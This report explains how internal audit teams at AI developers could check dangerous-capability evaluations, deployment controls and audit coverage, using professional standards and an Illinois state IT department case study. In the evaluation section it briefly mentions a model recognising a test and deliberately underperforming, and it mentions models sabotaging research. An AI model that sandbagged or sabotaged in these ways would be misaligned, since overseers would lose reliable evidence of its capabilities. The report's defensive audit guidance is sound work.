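# Internal audit at AI developers: staffing, independence and coverage

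## What internal audit is and what it would check at an AI developer

An internal audit team checks whether its own organisation's risk controls work and reports its findings to the board of directors. Such teams are standard at listed companies, financial firms and public bodies, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). The head of the team, usually called the chief audit executive, answers to the board rather than to the managers whose work the team examines.

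Suppose a company requires two signatures on every payment above £10,000. The finance department applies the rule. An internal auditor, who does not approve payments, checks a sample of large payments for both signatures, finds out who can send money without them, and tells the board how often the rule failed.

Companies that build advanced AI models depend on newer kinds of controls. Before a release, they run model evaluations, which test what a model can or tends to do, such as whether it can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. They also use deployment controls, such as release approvals, access limits and monitoring for misuse, to govern whether and how people may use a model. An internal audit function could check these tests and controls for the board, much as it checks payments. There is little public information about how far AI developers have auditors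 who do this.

### Two meanings of the term

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, defines internal auditing as "an independent, objective assurance and advisory service" in its *Glossary Comparison* (2024). Assurance is a statement meant to raise people's confidence in how an organisation governs itself and manages risk, and it always involves a comparison with set criteria. The criteria describe how the audited activity should be, and a finding is a gap between the criteria and what the auditor saw. An auditor therefore needs written criteria, which is easy with payments and harder with AI models, where accepted standards for a good test are still forming.

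People outside corporate governance often use "internal audit" for any audit that a company does in-house. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes this loose sense from the corporate one. Engineers who inspect a colleague's model are doing an internal audit in the loose sense, even if their own manager is in charge of the launch. The corporate function has a fixed scope (risk management, control and governance), provides assurance to the board, and sits outside senior management's chain of command. Classifications also differ on which auditors count as internal. METR, a research organisation that tests models for developers, does not regard itself as an auditor, but Schuett's definition makes it an external one because it is not part of the companies concerned. Another classification, based on whether the auditor and company have a contract,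 would make it internal.

Schuett uses "internal audit" in its corporate sense. His argument for an internal audit team starts with the board, whose non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer can report how large the company's risks are. The chief audit executive tells the directors how far to trust that report, for instance by warning them that its method is flawed.

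### The Three Lines Model

The IIA issued its Three Lines Model in 2020, revising an older "three lines of defence" scheme, and updated it in September 2024. The model divides risk management among people who run operations (first line), people who support, monitor and challenge them (second line) and internal auditors (third line). The board oversees all three lines. Outside auditors and regulators can add assurance.

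At an AI developer the division might look like this:

| Role | Who fills it | Part in a dangerous-capability test | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | Researchers and product teams | Build the model, supply it for testing, fix problems | Head of research or product |
| Second line | Safety, security and risk staff | Run the test, or challenge the researchers' own run | An executive without product duties |
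| Third line | Internal auditors | Check the test and the decision that followed | The board |
| External assurance | Outside auditors, regulators | Give a further check from outside | Their own organisations |

Safety teams are hard to place in the three lines. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, gave second-line duties to risk managers and to legal and compliance staff. He advised against giving them to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, whose members rarely thought of risk management as their job. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), divides the duties differently. Executives in charge of research and products own the risks. Another executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a vice president for the safety framework, supports and monitors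 the handling of those risks and conducts the risk assessments. A chief audit executive or similar person then gives assurance to the board. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may follow the Code or show by other means that they meet the EU's AI Act.

The Code's arrangement seems to fit better where a separate safety team already runs the evaluations. On either view, the people who run dangerous-capability tests are part of management. The IIA holds that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, even with a direct line to the board, because their advice and challenge feed into management's decisions. A safety team may therefore be unable to give the board an independent opinion of its own tests, even if it is very sceptical of the researchers.

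The model is useful for working out who should do what, but Schuett found no good studies of whether it reduces risk. He cites a 2015 survey by Huibers, with 14,518 respondents in 166 countries, in which three quarters of the internal auditors who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. Such wide adoption is poor evidence that organisations apply the model well. There is weak evidence that internal audit on its own reduces risk. Carcello and colleagues surveyed 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited with unaudited business units. Managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk, but the sample was small and the study measured only perception. Critics of the model also worry that several layers of checking create a false sense of security, since people in each layer can assume that another layer has caught the problem.

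### Running an evaluation and auditing one

An evaluator tests what a model can do, and an auditor checks whether the board can rely on the evaluator's answer. If evaluators give a model a set of break-in tasks and report the share it solved, the auditor looks for the evidence behind that figure.

Outsiders can act as evaluators or auditors. METR acts as an external evaluator when it runs tasks on a developer's model. Its review of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model, which Gomez and colleagues describe, was closer to an audit. OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain the model to reach dangerous levels of capability, and METR examined the test's method and recommended changes. METR worked from documents, had no access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and ran no tests itself.

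External auditors are further from management's influence than employees are. But Schuett notes that they may lack context, that companies may withhold sensitive material from them, and that they usually see the company at a single moment. He therefore treats external audit as a complement to internal audit.

Evaluating and auditing overlap somewhat. An auditor might rerun part of a test to see whether it gives the same number, and Schuett suggests that auditors with enough technical skill could themselves test a model for deceptive tendencies. But under the IIA's principles, auditors decline to give assurance on any activity for which they are, or recently were, responsible. If an audit team became the developer's regular evaluator, it could no longer audit those evaluations, and the board would need a qualified third party to do so.

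### One dangerous-capability test, from threshold to release

Suppose a developer has a safety framework, a document that ties safeguards to levels of capability. The framework requires extra safeguards before the developer sells any model that solves more than 35% of a set of network-attack tasks. The safety team tests a new model and reports a score of 30%, and management releases it.

The auditor starts with the threshold, checking which version of the framework was in force on the day of the test, who approved it, and whether anyone changed the threshold after seeing early scores. The auditor also asks why the developer chose 35% and why it chose these tasks. The choice of tests matters as much as the number, since a developer can miss a dangerous capability by never testing for it. Schuett suggests that auditors examine how the developer decides which evaluations to run and find out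 from industry bodies what other developers test.

The auditor next checks whether the tested model is the one in use, since developers often test versions from partway through training and keep changing the model afterwards. Gomez and colleagues propose comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested weights with one of the weights in use. (A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file is altered.) A match shows that the weights are the same, but a mismatch needs interpretation. In the glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, "model" generally covers several versions for the purpose of assessing risk, including those with few or no safeguards. Evaluators may have good reason to test an unguarded version that no customer will use. In that case, the auditor asks for the record of every change between the tested and released versions,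 and for the evaluators' reasons for thinking that none of the changes made the model more capable.

An auditor would also check how the test was run and scored. Suppose the safety team made 100 attempts, of which 30 succeeded and 20 ended early because the testing software crashed. Counting the crashes as failures gives a score of 30%, below the 35% threshold, while excluding them gives 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, which means the model needs extra safeguards. The team could choose either method in good faith, so the auditor would ask for the logs of all 100 attempts and for a counting rule dated before the test. The 37.5% is also uncertain. With 80 independent attempts, its standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the result doesn't establish whether the model's true success rate is above or below 35%. The auditor would therefore check whether the framework had a rule for close results.

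Repeated tests raise a similar problem. If a model is so near the threshold that each full run has an even chance of scoring above it, a team that makes four independent runs and reports only the lowest score will report a breach one time in sixteen. The auditor therefore wants to see abandoned and discarded runs as well as the reported one. Under the Code's Measure 10.1, signatories keep a detailed description of their evaluations, results and key decisions for the regulator. Many of the papers an auditor needs would therefore already exist, though the measure doesn't mention discarded runs.

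A test can be weak even if its logs are complete. Evaluators need good prompts, suitable tools and enough time to draw out what a model can do, a process called elicitation. The auditor would compare the set-up with what a capable attacker might use, and ask whether the test tasks had leaked into the training data. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately underperform. The auditor might not be able to detect this, but can ask what the evaluators did to look for it.

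To check a reported evaluation result, the auditor starts from the raw logs, reads a sample of transcripts and recalculates the score. Schuett points out that the people who evaluate a model have often helped to build it and have strong incentives to launch quickly, so they may unintentionally play down a worrying result. He proposes that auditors oversee the discussions in which staff interpret results. An auditor could also compare drafts of the evaluation report with the final text to see whether staff removed a warning.

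The last step is the release decision. The auditor checks who had the authority to approve it, whether that person had seen the 20 crashed attempts, and whether anyone could override the framework or did. Gomez and colleagues propose giving auditors the unredacted minutes of the board and its risk committee, so that they can look for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. They also suggest looking for cases in which the framework stopped or changed a release. If there are none, the auditor has to find out whether the thresholds are too lenient or the company's models have not come near them yet.

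In the invented case, the auditor might find that the framework had no rule for crashed attempts, that the team counted them in the way that permitted release, and that the executive who signed did not know. Management and the board would both receive the finding and decide whether to withdraw the model, repeat the test or accept the risk. The auditor cannot make or veto that decision, because the auditor would later have to audit it.

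### One deployment control

Suppose the developer adds a misuse filter, a program that reads requests and answers and blocks those that appear to seek or give help with a cyberattack. The auditor first assesses whether the filter would do its job if it worked as intended, by asking what it should block, what rate of misses the developer accepts, and who chose that rate. The auditor then checks whether it works in practice. This includes checking whether the filter is switched on for every route to the model, including the one the company's own staff use, and which customers are exempt. The auditor can also send in a disguised attack request to see whether the filter catches it and whether anybody responds to the alert.

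The practical check matters because a control can look sound on paper and fail in use. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known software weaknesses unpatched. Attackers exploited them in a large data breach in 2017. Gomez and colleagues also describe a hypothetical finding at an AI developer, where routine log deletion destroys conversation records before anyone can investigate an incident. An auditor with access only to policy documents would probably miss both problems. If a developer won't share its technical records, Gomez and colleagues say, internal audit should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions.

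Auditing just one test and one filter takes a lot of work, and a large developer has many of both, which it changes with every model. How many auditors would it need to keep up? Would they be independent enough to tell the board that a profitable release broke the company's own rules? Which tests and controls would they cover in a given year?

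## How professional standards judge independence and coverage

Professional rules for internal auditors address staffing, independence and coverage, but they are much more exact about independence than about how many auditors an organisation needs. The main set is the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which applies to any organisation with internal auditors, including one that hires them from an outside firm. The standards took effect on 9 January 2025, according to the IIA's introductory web page, *Complete Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024).

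Each standard contains requirements, marked by "must", and advice on carrying them out, marked by "should" or "may". Much of what auditors regard as normal practice on coverage is only advice. If a team can't meet a requirement, it may achieve the same aim another way, but the chief audit executive has to document the reason and explain it to the people affected.

Banks also have guidance from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of bank supervisors. The committee published *The internal audit function in banks* in 2012, drawing on lessons from the financial crisis, and its current guidance is in *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026). The guidance is a useful comparison for AI developers because a bank's internal auditors have an outside supervisor who can question their work and require the board to fix weaknesses in the team.

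### Tests of independence

Auditors distinguish independence from objectivity. A team is independent if nothing about its position threatens its ability to work without bias. An auditor is objective if they approach the work without bias and don't defer to other people's judgement. A board can make a team independent by changing whom it answers to, but an auditor on that team might still not be objective if they wrote the test they are auditing.

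The two bodies apply similar tests:

| Test | IIA | Basel Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses the head of audit? | The board authorises both, with input from management | The bank tells its supervisor about each appointment and departure |
| Who sets the head's pay? | Management, with input from the board | The bank, independently of the business lines and second-line staff under audit |
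| Who approves the team's charter, plan and budget? | The board | The board or its audit committee |
| What may auditors see? | All the data, records, people and property that their work requires | All records, data and property, including minutes of decision-making bodies |
| How long must auditors wait before auditing their former work? | 12 months | A "sufficiently long" period, with no figure |
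| How often must outsiders review the team? | At least every five years | "From time to time" |

(The charter is the document that sets out the team's purpose, authority and reporting line.)

Pay seems to be the weakest of the IIA's tests. A chief executive who can't dismiss the chief audit executive without the board may still be able to withhold a bonus. The IIA asks management to seek the board's views on pay and performance, but doesn't require management to follow them. The Basel Committee's rule is stricter because it keeps pay decisions away from the business and risk departments under audit, but it doesn't clearly exclude the chief executive. A developer's board could avoid the problem by setting the chief audit executive's pay itself.

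Most chief audit executives report to the board on their audit work and to a senior manager on administrative matters. The IIA regards the chief executive as the best choice for that manager. It warns that the audit's independence may be impaired if the chief audit executive reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury, which that officer also runs. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer whose chief audit executive reports administratively to the vice president in charge of model evaluations.

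Managers can obstruct an audit without refusing it. The IIA counts late delivery of information as interference, along with restrictions on access to people and records. At an AI developer, for example, a safety team might promise the auditor its raw test logs and hand them over a month after the model's release.

The Basel Committee adds a duty that would suit AI developers well. If a bank's senior management and its risk staff disagree sharply about how much risk the bank faces, and the risk staff don't tell the board, the head of internal audit should. If a developer's safety team thought a model was too dangerous to release and the head of research disagreed, the directors would hear about the dispute under this rule, not just that management had approved the release.

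The waiting period matters because AI developers would probably recruit some auditors from their own evaluation teams, which have the relevant skills. Under the IIA's rule, a former evaluator couldn't give assurance on their old tests for a year. Under a related rule, when a chief audit executive temporarily takes on a management job, an independent third party must provide assurance on that area during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards. The IIA warns that even 12 months may not be enough to remove the appearance of bias. The Basel Committee doesn't specify how long the wait should be, but it also recommends moving auditors between subjects, since doing similar work for a long time can weaken their judgement.

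For the five-yearly review, a company must either use a qualified outside assessor or assess its own audit team and have an outsider validate the result. Five years is a long interval in this industry. A developer that founded an audit team in late 2026 might not need an outside review until late 2031. Banks get more frequent scrutiny because the Basel Committee expects supervisors to assess internal audit regularly. The Committee also expects supervisors to demand a written plan for fixing any serious weakness, and it warns boards not to assume that their auditors are doing well just because the supervisor has found no fault.

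### Independence on paper

An audit team can pass most of these tests and still protect management. Schuett, in his case for internal audit at AI developers, cites work by Mélanie Roussy on this problem. For *Internal auditors' roles* (2013), Roussy interviewed internal auditors in Quebec's public administration, who were supposed to be watchdogs but mostly described themselves as helpers and protectors of the top manager. *Internal Audit: Is the 'Third Line of Defense' Effective as a Form of Governance?* (Roussy and Rodrigue, 2018) examines how chief audit executives manage impressions when they account for their work to the audit committee each year.

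Reporting directly to the board may create a new pressure on internal auditors. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, ran an experiment with experienced internal auditors. The auditors felt more personally threatened when they reported a high fraud risk to the audit committee than when they reported it to management, and they rated the risk lower when reporting to the committee. This may be because a manager can deal with a warning quietly, whereas a committee may demand answers from people the auditor works with every day.

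This evidence comes from settings quite unlike an AI developer. Roussy studied government auditors in one province, and the experiment measured responses to a hypothetical case. All three studies predate the 2024 standards. They still give reason to doubt that a reporting line alone makes auditors speak freely.

The IIA's standards partly address the concerns these studies raise, because they give duties to directors and executives as well as to auditors. The board should meet the chief audit executive without management present. The chief audit executive must give the board the facts of any disagreement with senior management that could affect the team's work, so that the board can decide whether to intervene. The IIA also lists pressure to suppress or change findings as a possible impairment of independence, and the chief audit executive must report possible impairments to the board.

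But this reply relies on the chief audit executive to report pressure from the people who set their pay. The IIA's examples of evidence that a team is independent are mostly documents, such as the charter and board minutes. An organisation like those Roussy studied could probably produce all of them.

Evidence of what happens during audits would be harder to fake. The IIA's *Performance Measurement Tool* (2025) lists measures that a company can adapt, including the share of findings that auditors removed from a draft report and the share of conclusions that management disputed. A reviewer could pick some removed findings and ask who wanted each one removed and why. Many removals will be innocent, because managers often correct mistakes in a draft. But if the auditors at an AI developer repeatedly dropped findings about release decisions after meeting the head of product, the board would want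 to know. It might also be a bad sign if management never disputed a conclusion.

The IIA places both of these measures under "stakeholder expectations", next to satisfaction surveys of the board, senior management and the staff under audit. If a company used the surveys to decide the chief audit executive's bonus, it would reward the executive for being agreeable. A board could keep the surveys out of pay decisions and still use them for other purposes, such as finding out whether reports are clear.

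### From audit universe to approved plan

No audit team can examine everything each year, so the chief audit executive has to choose what to audit. The usual method starts with an audit universe, a list of everything the team could audit. The IIA suggests including business units, processes, programmes and systems. An AI developer's list might include dangerous-capability tests, release approvals, the security of model weights and staff access to unreleased models, as well as payroll and travel expenses.

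The chief audit executive then assesses the risk in each unit and compares it with what is known about the unit's controls. A high-risk unit with untested controls gets high priority, while one whose controls auditors recently found sound may be able to wait. The IIA requires this assessment at least once a year, and the chief audit executive must consider the views of the board and senior management.

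Auditors can start with management's own list of risks, but the IIA advises them to check it independently and rely on it only if they have concluded that the company's risk management works. At an AI developer, an audit team that copied the safety department's list of dangerous capabilities would repeat any omissions. For instance, if the department had never considered that a model might sabotage research, the audit plan would not cover sabotage tests.

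The next step is to find out what others already check. The IIA suggests an assurance map, a table that matches each major risk with the people who provide assurance on it. The map might show that three teams check data privacy but nobody checks who can switch off a misuse filter. Internal auditors may rely on other people's work, including an outside evaluator's, if they document why it is reliable. They remain responsible for their own conclusions, so they would need to check the evaluator's competence, methods and conflicts of interest.

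The chief audit executive estimates how much time each audit needs and compares the total with the hours available. The plan should include a reason for each audit and leave some hours free for unexpected work. The board must approve the plan and any significant change to it. If the plan omits an audit of a high-risk area, the chief audit executive must explain why to the board and senior management. Directors may find that explanation more useful than the list of planned audits.

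A yearly audit plan can go out of date quickly. The IIA says organisations in changing conditions may need to revise their plans every six months, quarterly or even monthly. The Chartered IIA's *Risk assessments and prioritisation of internal audit work*, guidance from the profession's body in the UK and Ireland, advises auditors to reconsider planned coverage whenever a unit's risk changes. An AI developer's risks might change when it releases a model, finds a new capability in testing, or gives a model access to more of its internal systems.

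*A chance to reframe Internal Audit*, by the consultancy PwC, points out that the standards don't explicitly require a detailed audit universe or a formal calculation of coverage. A simple comparison of the audit plan with the company's main risks could be enough. The Basel Committee, however, expects every activity of a bank, including outsourced ones, to be within internal audit's scope. An AI developer that followed the same rule couldn't exclude its model tests from internal audit by giving them to a contractor.

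### Measuring coverage

The IIA's performance tool describes its measures in words and leaves companies to set their own targets. Four measures are especially helpful for judging coverage and whether audits lead to repairs:

- **Plan completion rate** = audits finished in the year ÷ audits planned for the year
- **High-risk coverage** = high-risk units audited within their set interval ÷ all high-risk units
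- **Age of last audit** = today's date − date of the unit's last audit
- **On-time fix rate** = findings fixed by their due date ÷ findings due in the period

A board can also calculate coverage of the whole audit universe by giving each unit a weight that reflects its risk:

- **Overall coverage** = total weight of units audited within their set interval ÷ total weight of all units

Suppose an AI developer divides its 20 auditable units into three groups. The high-risk group covers dangerous-capability tests, release approvals, weight security, misuse filters and staff access to unreleased models. By the end of the year, the figures are as follows:

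| | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Longest interval between audits | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| Work per audit | 12 staff-weeks | 6 staff-weeks | 4 staff-weeks |
| Audits planned this year | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Audits finished this year | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Units audited within their interval | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The team finished nine of its ten planned audits, a completion rate of 90%. But it audited only one of the five high-risk units on time, so its high-risk coverage is 20%. It postponed the tenth audit, on release approvals, because everyone involved was busy with a launch.

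Everyone in this example may have acted in good faith. Low-risk audits are quick and the staff being audited have time to help, while high-risk audits need specialists and often clash with urgent work. If the board judges the audit team by its completion rate, the team can raise that rate most easily by planning more low-risk audits, such as audits of travel expenses.

The completion rate can rise further without any more auditing, because the IIA's tool measures completion against the plan "as adjusted and approved". If the board agrees to postpone the audit of release approvals, the plan shrinks to nine audits and completion rises to 100%, while high-risk coverage stays at 20%. A board could guard against this by asking for completion rates against both the original and revised plans.

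Overall coverage depends on the weights. If high-, medium- and low-risk units have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the total weight is 35. The units audited on time have a total weight of 21 (3 for the high-risk unit, 8 for the medium-risk units and 10 for the low-risk units), so overall coverage is 60%.

The planned audits would take 60 staff-weeks. For the same amount of work, the team could replace the six low-risk audits with two more high-risk ones. If it did this and again failed to finish one high-risk audit, it would complete five audits out of six, and its completion rate would fall from 90% to 83%. High-risk coverage would triple to 60%. Overall coverage would remain 60%, because the six low-risk units that became overdue would carry the same total weight as the two extra high-risk units covered.

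With weights of 10, 3 and 1, the second plan has higher overall coverage, at 61% against 43% for the first. The choice of weights can decide which plan looks better, and no set is obviously correct. It seems safer to report high-risk coverage separately, since nobody can raise it by auditing expenses. People can still manipulate it by reclassifying a high-risk unit as medium risk or leaving it off the list, so the board would need to see those changes too.

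Coverage figures treat a unit that is one week overdue for an audit and a unit that has never had one as equally uncovered. Listing the age of the last audit for each high-risk unit, and marking those that have never had one, distinguishes the two. For model evaluations, age in months may be misleading, because an audit from five months ago might concern a test of a model that the developer has since replaced. The developer could also count the models it has released since the audit.

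Deadline extensions can also inflate the on-time fix rate. If 40 findings fall due in a year and managers fix 30 by the deadline, the rate is 75%. But if managers obtain extensions into the next year for eight of the others, and the company counts only the new dates, the rate rises to 30 out of 32, or 94%. Using the original due dates prevents this. Even a prompt fix may not work, so the IIA also suggests measuring how many completed fixes achieved the intended result and how many findings recur.

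Professional guidance gives plan completion limited weight. The IIA's tool treats it as a measure of efficiency and lists coverage of high-risk units separately, as a measure of effectiveness. The Chartered IIA's *Measuring Internal Audit Performance Example Framework* classes both plan completion and the share of management actions carried out as measures of activity rather than impact. Completion is still worth tracking, because a team that leaves much of its plan undone has a problem, as Illinois's state IT department did. But a high completion rate gives little reassurance unless the plan contained the right audits.

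### When there are too few auditors

The IIA sets no minimum size for an internal audit team, either in headcount or as a share of a company's staff. Its standards allow for a team of one, though a lone auditor needs outside help to check the quality of their work. The Basel Committee also gives no number, but asks for a team "commensurate" with the bank's size, operations and complexity.

The IIA prescribes a procedure for deciding on resources rather than a number of staff. The chief audit executive must judge whether the team has enough people, money and technology to fulfil its mandate and finish its plan. If it doesn't, the chief audit executive must develop a strategy for getting them and tell the board how the shortage will affect the team's work. The wording on staff is fairly soft, since the chief audit executive "must strive to ensure" that they are sufficient. They must also be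 appropriate, meaning that they have the right mix of skills. For example, a team of ten accountants might be large enough to audit a developer's finances but lack the skills to assess its dangerous-capability tests.

The IIA lists several remedies for a shortage: training, hiring, relying on other assurance providers, contracting with an outside firm, or borrowing an expert from elsewhere in the company as a "guest auditor". The last option would appeal to an AI developer because its own researchers know its models best, but a borrowed researcher could not audit their own recent work and would later return to a manager whose department they might have criticised.

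The Basel Committee recommends that large banks mostly use their own staff for internal audit, and bring in outside experts for limited tasks when they need special knowledge or are temporarily short of staff. The head of audit should try to ensure that the bank's auditors learn from these experts, for example by working alongside them. An expert who has recently advised the bank on a subject shouldn't audit it until a reasonable time has passed. At an AI developer, this could prevent a firm that had just helped design the evaluations from auditing them.

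Staffing can also affect independence. The IIA counts a budget cut as a possible impairment of independence if it leaves the audit team unable to meet the responsibilities in its charter. The Basel Committee holds that when a board approves an audit plan, it also accepts that a suitable budget will be available. On either view, directors who approve a plan that their auditors can't carry out share responsibility for the audit work left undone.

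The standards still leave the board much freedom. A developer could employ one auditor, hear every year that most high-risk units will go unexamined, and arguably still follow the IIA's rules on staffing. The safeguard is that the directors must face this choice, so the IIA recommends that each plan list the audits the team would do next if it had more resources. In the invented company, auditing all five high-risk units as well as the planned medium- and low-risk ones would take 96 staff-weeks, but the team has only 60. The directors could then decide whether checking three more high-risk units is worth another 36 staff-weeks, most of one auditor's working year.

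## Illinois's IT department: planned audits left undone

The Illinois Department of Innovation and Technology runs computer systems for other state agencies. It dates from 2016, when an executive order required 38 agencies to hand over their IT staff and equipment. State examiners have criticised its internal auditing in every review since the first, which covered the two years to June 2018. The examiners reported how many planned audits the department left unfinished, who was in charge and what managers promised to fix, all of which is hard to find out about an AI developer.

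The department's audit duties come from a state law, the Fiscal Control and Internal Auditing Act. According to the examiners, section 2003 of the Act requires the head of each covered agency to ensure that there is a two-year audit plan and to approve it before the fiscal year begins. Auditors must review all major systems of accounting and administrative control, such as purchasing, at least once every two years. They must also test whether the agency receives and spends public money lawfully. The Act is stricter about audit frequency than the IIA's standards, which let each organisation decide how often to audit each unit.

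The Illinois Auditor General, an outside auditor for the whole state government, must examine every state agency at least every two years. Private accounting firms examined this department on the Auditor General's behalf. They checked, among many other things, whether the department's own auditors had done what the Act requires.

### Four of eight audits in fiscal 2021

The Illinois Auditor General's *State Compliance Examination* (2023) covers the two years to June 2022. In fiscal 2021 (July 2020 to June 2021), the state's IT department did not complete four of its eight planned audits. It also failed to review all its major systems within the two years the law allows. The examiners rated the finding a material weakness, meaning there was a reasonable possibility that the department would not prevent or catch a breach of important rules in time. Managers said a lack of resources had contributed.

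The examiners didn't name the eight planned audits, so it is hard to judge how much the four missing ones mattered. Skipping audits of small, well-run systems may have done little harm, but the 50% completion rate understates the problem if the department skipped an audit of its process for changing live computer systems.

The department also had no record of when the fiscal 2021 audit plan was submitted or of its approval by the secretary, who is the department's chief executive. The secretary may well have approved the plan on time, but nobody could show this. The date matters because a plan approved late in the year can leave out audits that the auditors have already failed to do. The same missing records would be a problem at an AI developer whose board approved the year's audits only after the main model releases.

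The examination's list of officials shows the chief internal auditor's post as vacant from 29 September 2020 to 15 February 2021, which is 140 days, or 38% of the fiscal year. The examiners don't link the missed audits to the vacancy, and the department's record in other years suggests that the vacancy was not the main cause.

### The finding from 2018 to 2025

| Fiscal years examined | Report date | Planned audits not completed | Audits of major systems | All findings (repeated) |
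|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | June 2019 | 3 of 5, in 2018 | None | 30 (first examination) |
| 2019–20 | May 2021 | 7 of 15 | None | 28 (23) |
| 2021–22 | March 2023 | 4 of 8, in 2021 | Not all within two years | 26 (23) |
| 2023–24 | July 2025 | No figure in the public digest | No details in the public digest | 20 (18) |

The department completed 40% of its planned audits in fiscal 2018 and 53% in fiscal 2019 and 2020 combined. It had a chief internal auditor throughout those three years. In fiscal 2021, when the post was vacant for more than a third of the year, it completed 50%. The vacancy may have contributed to that year's shortfall, but the department had already been leaving about half of its planned audits undone.

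From fiscal 2018 to fiscal 2021, the department planned 28 audits and finished 14. Some of the 28 may be the same audit carried forward from one plan to the next, so the department may have missed fewer than 14 separate subjects. The team finished two audits in fiscal 2018 and about four a year after that, but the plan also grew, from five audits to about eight a year.

The first examination, the Illinois Auditor General's *Compliance Examination* for the two years to June 2018, found problems with the quality of the work as well as the quantity. It reported that the department couldn't explain how it had chosen its audits and had no plan based on risk. In the audits that the team had finished, which a completion rate would count as done, some findings lacked supporting evidence, and there was no record of managers' responses or of any later check that managers had fixed the problems.

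Managers blamed the missed audits on the delay in hiring a chief internal auditor and other audit staff. The department had no internal auditors of its own until June 2017, and another department's audit team covered it in fiscal 2017. In its reply of June 2019, the department said it was developing a risk-based plan and would have people to carry out the required reviews once it had filled its audit posts. It didn't say how many posts there were or when it would fill them.

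The Illinois Auditor General's next *Compliance Examination*, for the two years to June 2020, no longer listed the lack of a risk-based plan or the poor audit records, so the department had probably made some progress. But the examination found that the team still carried out no audits of the accounting and administrative controls of major systems. The team completed eight of 15 planned audits, but these provided no coverage of the systems to which the law gives priority.

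The department replied in spring 2021 that it had hired a new chief internal auditor in February and would complete planned audits and review major systems at least once every two years. When the fiscal year ended about two months later, half the planned audits were undone, though the new head had had too little time to be fairly blamed for that. The examiners listed no unfinished audits for fiscal 2022, his first full year. That may be a real improvement, but they didn't state that the team had completed the plan, and they still found that reviews of major systems had fallen behind.

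The Illinois Auditor General's latest *State Compliance Examination* of the department, released on 17 July 2025, shows that the problem persists in some form. Its digest lists internal audit among 20 findings, 18 of which are repeats, but doesn't describe what the internal auditors failed to do. Judging by the order of the list, internal audit appears to be finding 11, which the examiners classed as a significant deficiency dating back to 2018. A significant deficiency is one step less serious than a material weakness, so the team may have improved without yet meeting the law's requirements.

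The chief internal auditor who started in February 2021 still held the post in April 2025, when he attended a meeting about the findings of the Illinois Auditor General's *Technology Management Revolving Fund (Fund 304) Financial Audit* (2025), so a vacancy in that post can't explain the latest finding. The cause may have been too few auditors under him, a lack of the right skills among them, or overly ambitious plans, but the published findings don't show which.

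The problem has persisted even though an outside body reports it publicly every two years. The Legislative Audit Commission, a bipartisan group of state lawmakers, reviews the examinations and can call agency heads to explain repeated findings, but even this scrutiny doesn't guarantee that agencies fix them. WTOP News' *Illinois lawmakers grill Department of Corrections after audit shows dozens of failures* (2026) describes one such hearing for a different department, which had 40 findings. The commission didn't vote to accept the findings, so the department has to return and answer more questions. One of the department's problems, with overtime pay, had persisted since 2014 despite earlier promises to address it.

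### Did thin auditing cause the control failures?

The IT department also had serious problems with the controls that its auditors might have checked. According to finding 2022-012, the department didn't give examiners the complete and accurate lists they requested of application changes, administrator access requests, incident tickets and other records, so the examiners couldn't test those records.

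An auditor needs a complete list because a sample can only represent the list it comes from. Suppose an AI developer gives its auditor a list of 40 changes to its models, and the 10 that the auditor checks were all properly approved. If engineers made another 15 changes without recording them, the auditor learns nothing from the sample about those 15, which are the most likely to lack approval.

In other tests for the same finding, the examiners found changes that staff had not properly approved. Some changes had no test plan, or no "backout plan" for undoing them if they went wrong. Some emergency changes had no review afterwards, and the department's guides to managing changes contradicted one another. In the previous examination, the examiners had found an emergency change that one person had both created and approved.

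Similar failures would be worrying at an AI developer, where a model might reach users without a completed test, or the person who wants the release might also approve it. The evidence doesn't show that the department's systems went wrong because its auditors missed half their audits.

The missed audits may not have caused the control failures, since both may have the same cause. Managers blamed a lack of resources for both, and also blamed "system limitations" for the control failures. A department short of money and staff would probably have both problems even if neither caused the other. The department was also still absorbing staff and equipment from dozens of agencies, which would strain any process for approving changes. And there is no comparison with a similar department that completed all its audits.

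The timing doesn't show a clear link either. From the first examination to the second, the audit team's completion rate rose from 40% to 53%, but the examiners' rating of the weaknesses in IT controls worsened from a significant deficiency to a material weakness. Two examinations are far too few to show that auditing made no difference, but they don't suggest that it was the deciding factor.

Managers already knew about the weaknesses. The examiners reported problems with IT controls in all four examinations. An internal audit that found the same missing approvals would have repeated findings that managers had already accepted in writing. The department still needed to fix the weaknesses, which auditors don't do.

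Internal auditors could still have reported problems, such as unapproved changes, much sooner than the examiners, whose reports come out long after the events. The public examination covering July 2022, for example, appeared three years later. The auditors could also have checked every few months whether managers had made the repairs they had promised, but the first examination found no evidence of such checks.

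The department's detailed plans for fixing these weaknesses are in separate reports on its IT controls, not in the examinations. An AI developer might have good reason to keep such plans private, because a detailed list of security weaknesses would help attackers. Outsiders would then have to rely on someone who had seen the plans.

### Who answered the findings

The chief internal auditor sent the department's replies to the 2023 examination. Most of the examination's 26 findings concerned work other than the auditor's own, such as bills paid late or access not removed after staff had left. The department replied to the access finding by promising to automate more of its identity and access controls.

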